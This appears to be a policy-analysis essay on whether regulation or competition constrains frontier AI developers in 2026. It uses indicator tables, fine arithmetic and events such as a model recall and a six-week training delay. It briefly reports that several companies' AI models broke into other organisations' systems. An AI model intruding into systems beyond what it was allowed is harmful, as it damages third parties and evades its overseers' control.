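Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, shows why the signs are useful. Wages there suggest that a shortage of skills doesn't explain its poverty, even though its workers had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker in 2010. They earned about 36 percent less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and employers who were short of skills would have bid wages up. The second sign was absent in Ghana, where income per person stagnated after 1970 even though schooling expanded greatly. Counting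 AI laws has a somewhat similar weakness to counting years of school, since the number of laws can grow without much effect on what developers do.

Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, objects that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost any problem turns out to be a major constraint in some context. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, found it especially hard to disprove that a lack of finance is the problem. Competition in AI is just as hard to rule out, because it can explain both why a company released a model (to win customers) and why it delayed one (to protect its reputation with them). The test is only useful if people agree beforehand which observations would count against each force.

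### The four signs in frontier AI

Both forces can bind, sometimes on different decisions at the same company, so the test has to cover each of them:

| Sign | If oversight binds | If competition binds |
|---|---|---|
| High price on escape | Companies make costly changes to get a restriction lifted | Companies pay heavily to avoid falling behind |
| Large response to a change | Releases or training runs move when a rule tightens or loosens | They move when a rival launches a strong model |
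| Efforts to get round it | Companies keep models in-house, relabel research or leave a market | Companies seek a common limit, or slow down in ways that cost little |
| Least exposed do best | Developers that a rule doesn't cover gain ground | Developers under less commercial pressure take more care |

A company's support for a limit on all developers is a sign of competitive pressure, because a company can't escape a race alone. But a company may also support a law because it expects to gain from it, so this support is weaker evidence than an actual delay.

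### Orders, testing and safety work

The most direct indicator is how many decisions developers have changed because an authority ordered them to. For frontier releases, the clear case is the June recall. The European Commission's planned investigations have not yet produced an order.

The number of orders can be low because oversight is weak, because it works so well that nobody needs an order, or because officials use informal pressure instead. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, cites a source who said officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and told it to withdraw the models. The letter came more than four hours later. If Anthropic had agreed at once, officials might not have issued an order.

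A single order also does not establish a policy. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reports that Dean Ball found the recall "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. A second order under a published standard would be much better evidence for oversight than another unexpected order without one.

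Testing time before release is harder to track. A useful measure would be the number of days testers have with a finished model before the public can use it. Officials had about six weeks with GPT-5.6, but one figure can't show a trend. Comparing models released just after a rival's launch with models released in quieter months would reveal more, because competition should shorten testing for the first group.

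A shorter testing period does not always mean less testing, because AI agents can run many tests quickly. A long period may also achieve little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the tests developers already run constrain them. Counting the releases that a failed test delayed or changed would therefore be more informative than counting the days spent testing.

The share of staff and computing power that developers devote to safety is a more direct measure of care. Anthropic has moved engineers into safety and security work, and OpenAI has expanded its monitoring. The dates of such changes help show what caused them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began transferring product engineers to security in April, before both the June order and the Hugging Face breach, so neither can have prompted the transfers, though either may have increased them.

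One indicator is the share of resources that AI companies devote to safety work. The share is more informative than the absolute amount, which rises at any company that is growing fast. Companies can easily inflate either figure because they decide what counts as safety work. A rise in the share would suggest that regulation is the stronger force if it occurred mainly at companies covered by a new rule, and soon after the rule took effect.

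### How rivals respond to a slowdown

When one developer slows down, its rivals can slow down too, carry on as before or speed up. So far they have mostly carried on as before. OpenAI did respond within hours to Anthropic's November announcement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. They did not postpone a training run of their own.

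Antitrust law makes this indicator hard to read. Lawfare describes a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause similar work, and all of them would resume once they met safety thresholds. The legal risk grows as developers commit more firmly to pausing together, while a company that pauses on its own runs little risk.

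A company that wanted to match a rival's pause would have good reason to wait a few weeks and give a different explanation. Outsiders could mistake restraint for indifference, or a launch planned months earlier for an attempt to exploit the pause. Changes to a schedule the company had already disclosed would be the best evidence either way.

### Penalties, and what a fine is worth in days

Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the planned EU investigations concern such attacks, and neither has led to a fine so far.

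A lack of penalties can mean that companies obey the law, that the law doesn't cover what they did, or that officials don't know what they did. The last is a real possibility, since Google's intrusions took place in May and the company disclosed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

The size of penalties matters as much as their number. The EU's rules for general-purpose models cap fines on big developers at 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. On its own, a fine of that size deters a company only if it would gain less than that by breaking the rule.

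Suppose a company skips a required test and releases a model *d* days early. Let *a* be the extra profit it makes on each of those days, as a fraction of its usual daily revenue, and let *p* be the probability of the full fine. Breaking the rule pays if

a × d > 11 × p

If the company gains 90 days by skipping a review and is certain to be fined, it still profits once the new model adds daily profit of more than about 12 percent of usual daily revenue. If the chance of a fine is one in two, the threshold falls to 6 percent. For a gain of 30 days, the thresholds are 37 and 18 percent. So a fine might well stop a company from skipping a short review, but is much less likely to do so for a long one.

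A fast-growing company faces an even smaller deterrent, because the AI Act bases fines on turnover from the preceding financial year. A fine on Anthropic in 2026 could be at most 3 percent of its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. That is $138 million, or about 15 hours of revenue at October's rate. Even if the fine were certain, releasing a model 90 days early would cover it if the release added profit equal to 0.7 percent of revenue each day.

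The limit on fines will be much higher in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue. If Anthropic's revenue stays at October's rate through the fourth quarter, it will total roughly $53 billion for the year. The largest fine would then be about $1.6 billion, or a week of revenue at October's rate.

The formula leaves out legal costs and damage to a company's reputation, which discourage breaking the rule, and the value of getting ahead of rivals, which encourages it.

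A developer may worry more about losing access to a market than about a fine. A fine takes a fixed sum, while an order to withdraw a model stops all further revenue from it in that market. If, for illustration, the EU supplied a fifth of a developer's revenue, losing the whole market for 55 days would cost as much as the largest fine, and losing it for a year would cost nearly seven times as much. Some customers would also switch to a rival and stay there.

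The threat has to be credible, though, and withdrawing a useful model also hurts the regulator's own citizens and businesses. The US government faced this problem in June. According to Mayer Brown, two weeks after the recall it let organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, before settling the rest of the dispute. A company that knows a regulator depends on its product may expect any ban to be short.

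### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying can indicate how much a company would pay to escape a rule, because a company that expects the rule to cost it nothing has little reason to spend money opposing it.

Election spending is a similar indicator. By October 2025 the industry had backed several super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that people expected Leading the Future and Meta's own super PACs to buy favourable AI rules, as the crypto industry's Fairshake was thought to have done for crypto. He considered the threat overstated because there was little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections.

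Later events fit his view better than the fear. A year later, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, and voters had elected a majority more likely to regulate. But voters choose parties for many reasons, so the election result doesn't show how much the AI money achieved. Complete spending totals for 2026 won't be available until after the filings due in January.

Those totals have to be sorted by what the money was meant to achieve, because AI companies also try to shape rules that they say they want, as Burke reported in September in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*. A large sum can also be small relative to a company's revenue. Anthropic earned about $222 million a day at October's rate, so it could fund a $200 million campaign with less than a day's revenue. Such spending shows only the minimum that a company thinks a rule would cost it, and the true figure could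 be many times higher.

The outcome of lobbying is more informative than the amount spent on it. If lawmakers pass a rule that companies spent heavily to oppose, oversight has become stronger. If a bill loses its strongest clause after such a campaign, competition is probably still the stronger force, although the clause might have failed anyway.

### Share-price reactions

Share prices can be used to estimate how investors, who have money at stake, expect a rule to affect a developer. If they expect it to slow the developer or raise its costs, the shares should fall when they learn of it. Economists usually subtract the price change they would have expected given how the whole market moved, then treat the rest as the effect of the news.

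Investors evidently didn't panic about Anthropic slowing down. Its shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay and called for stricter laws, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The evidence does not show that investors welcomed the delay. The prospectus had already disclosed it, and it coincided with purchases by index funds. The shares had also traded for only 11 days, too short a time to establish how they normally move. And investors may have thought that Congress would never pass what Amodei proposed.

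The ideal event to study is a surprise, such as a court ruling or a close vote, that affects some developers and not others. If shares in the covered companies fall and shares in the others don't, investors expect the rule to bind. If neither group's shares move, investors either expect the rule to change little or saw it coming.

### Independent safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts judged nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic did best with a C+, and no company earned an A in any category, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's report called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

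Such grades let outsiders compare companies that describe their own safety work in different ways. But the judges relied on public data and on what companies told them, so a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, said the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models openly. The institute is not neutral either, since Tegmark campaigns for AI regulation.

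Mistral came last of the nine companies, and it was the only one with its headquarters in the European Union, which has the strictest frontier rules in force. This is only weak evidence against the idea that strict laws produce careful companies, because the Commission's enforcement powers began after the grades came out and the Act also covers American companies that sell in Europe. A better test would be whether grades rise more over the next few editions at companies that a rule covers than at companies it doesn't.

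### The indicators together

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would favour oversight | Would favour competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by legal order | One clear recall, lasting 18 days | Orders under a published standard that also reach training or internal use | No orders after serious incidents |
| Testing time before release | About six weeks of official access to GPT-5.6 | Tests stay as long when a rival launches | Tests get shorter when a rival launches |
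| Safety's share of staff and computing | More of both at OpenAI and Anthropic | The share rises most where a new rule applies | The share falls as budgets grow |
| Rivals' response to a slowdown | No matching pause | Rivals slow down once outsiders can check that others have | Rivals bring launches forward |
| Penalties imposed | A California lawsuit pending; EU investigations planned | Penalties larger than the gain, or loss of market access | Small or late fines |
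| Lobbying and election spending | Complete 2026 totals due in January | Strict rules pass despite heavy spending | Rules weaken after heavy spending |
| Share prices | Anthropic up 15.9 percent on the day of its announcement | Covered companies fall on news of a strict rule | Shares ignore new rules but fall when a company delays |
| Independent safety grades | C+ at best | Grades rise most where a new rule applies | Grades fall as the race tightens |

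The rows do not matter equally, so adding them up to get a score would be misleading. An order that stopped one training run would be stronger evidence than a better grade for every company.

### The recall and the November delay under the four signs

The June recall has most of the signs of a binding rule. Anthropic made major concessions to escape it, including a stricter classifier that annoys paying customers.

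The response was also large, and it followed each change in the order. Mythos 5 came back under the department's first exemptions, which, as Mayer Brown points out, did not cover Fable 5. Fable 5 came back only after the department lifted the remaining controls. This sequence is close to an experiment that loosens a restriction one step at a time.

There is less evidence on the other two signs. Anthropic did not try to get around the order, and could hardly have done so while officials were watching it so closely. The clearest avoidance came from the wider industry. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes a "voluntary" review backed by the threat of immediate export controls, so a developer may join the review to avoid the controls. It is unclear whether less exposed companies gained, because 18 days is a short time and OpenAI soon faced its own restrictions. Still, oversight plainly determined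 when customers could use Fable 5.

By contrast, the delay that Anthropic announced in November suggests that competition is stronger. No authority required the delay, so the company had no rule to escape. Competition meets three of the four signs. Amodei thinks even six weeks is a substantial concession because American rivals are so close, which implies that going slower would put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic also responded when competitive pressure rose. The Standard reports that after GPT-6 Astra launched, it accounted for about 13 percent of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8 percent for Claude Fable. Within the same month, Anthropic was weighing a new release and had launched Claude Opus 5.5.

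Anthropic also reduced the disadvantage of waiting. It continued smaller research projects, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News. He asked Congress for limits that would apply to every frontier developer.

The evidence on the fourth sign counts against competition as the stronger force. Google earns far more from other businesses than Anthropic does, so it should have found it easier to slow down, but it kept releasing new models. Perhaps Google's managers think AI threatens its business more than its income suggests, or perhaps they see the technology as less dangerous than Anthropic's managers do.

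The six-week delay also shows that competition left Anthropic some room to wait. But Anthropic decided how long to wait with its rivals' positions in mind, and the government had no part in the decision. Competition limited how long a developer would postpone training in November, although oversight had controlled a release in June.

### Dates to watch in 2027

- **January, Anthropic's training run.** The company plans to begin the pretraining it postponed, but WSOC-TV reports that it will wait longer if its safety progress is unsatisfactory. A second delay while rivals advance would weaken the case that competition prevails. A start on schedule would strengthen that case somewhat, unless outside evaluators confirm that the safety work is complete.
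- **20 and 31 January, spending reports.** Companies file their federal lobbying figures for the last quarter of 2026, and political committees then file their year-end accounts. Heavy spending against frontier rules would show that companies expect those rules to cost them something. It would favour competition only if the bills then got weaker.
- **31 January, the White House accord.** Six companies are due to set minimum internal standards. Standards that could stop a release, with auditors free to report a breach, would favour oversight. Standards that describe existing practice would leave the verdict where it is.
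- **January to March, California.** The new governor has promised to start on the November report. A special session that passed shutdown powers and a cap on AI-run research would be the largest shift towards oversight on this list. An ordinary bill, which would take effect only in 2028, would favour competition in the meantime.
- **During the year, the European Commission.** If it opens investigations and makes OpenAI or Anthropic change how it tests models in-house, oversight will have reached a stage of development that it has barely touched. If it accepts that the research exemption covers such testing, competition will keep that stage largely to itself.
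- **During the year, New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect. A penalty for late reporting would favour oversight a little. If journalists again uncover incidents months before officials hear of them, that would count against it.
- **27 and 28 November, the Manchester Compact.** Signatures alone should not change anyone's mind. A commitment by the United States and China to let outsiders check their developers would favour oversight, because it would weaken the argument that a country that slows down simply hands the lead to its rival.
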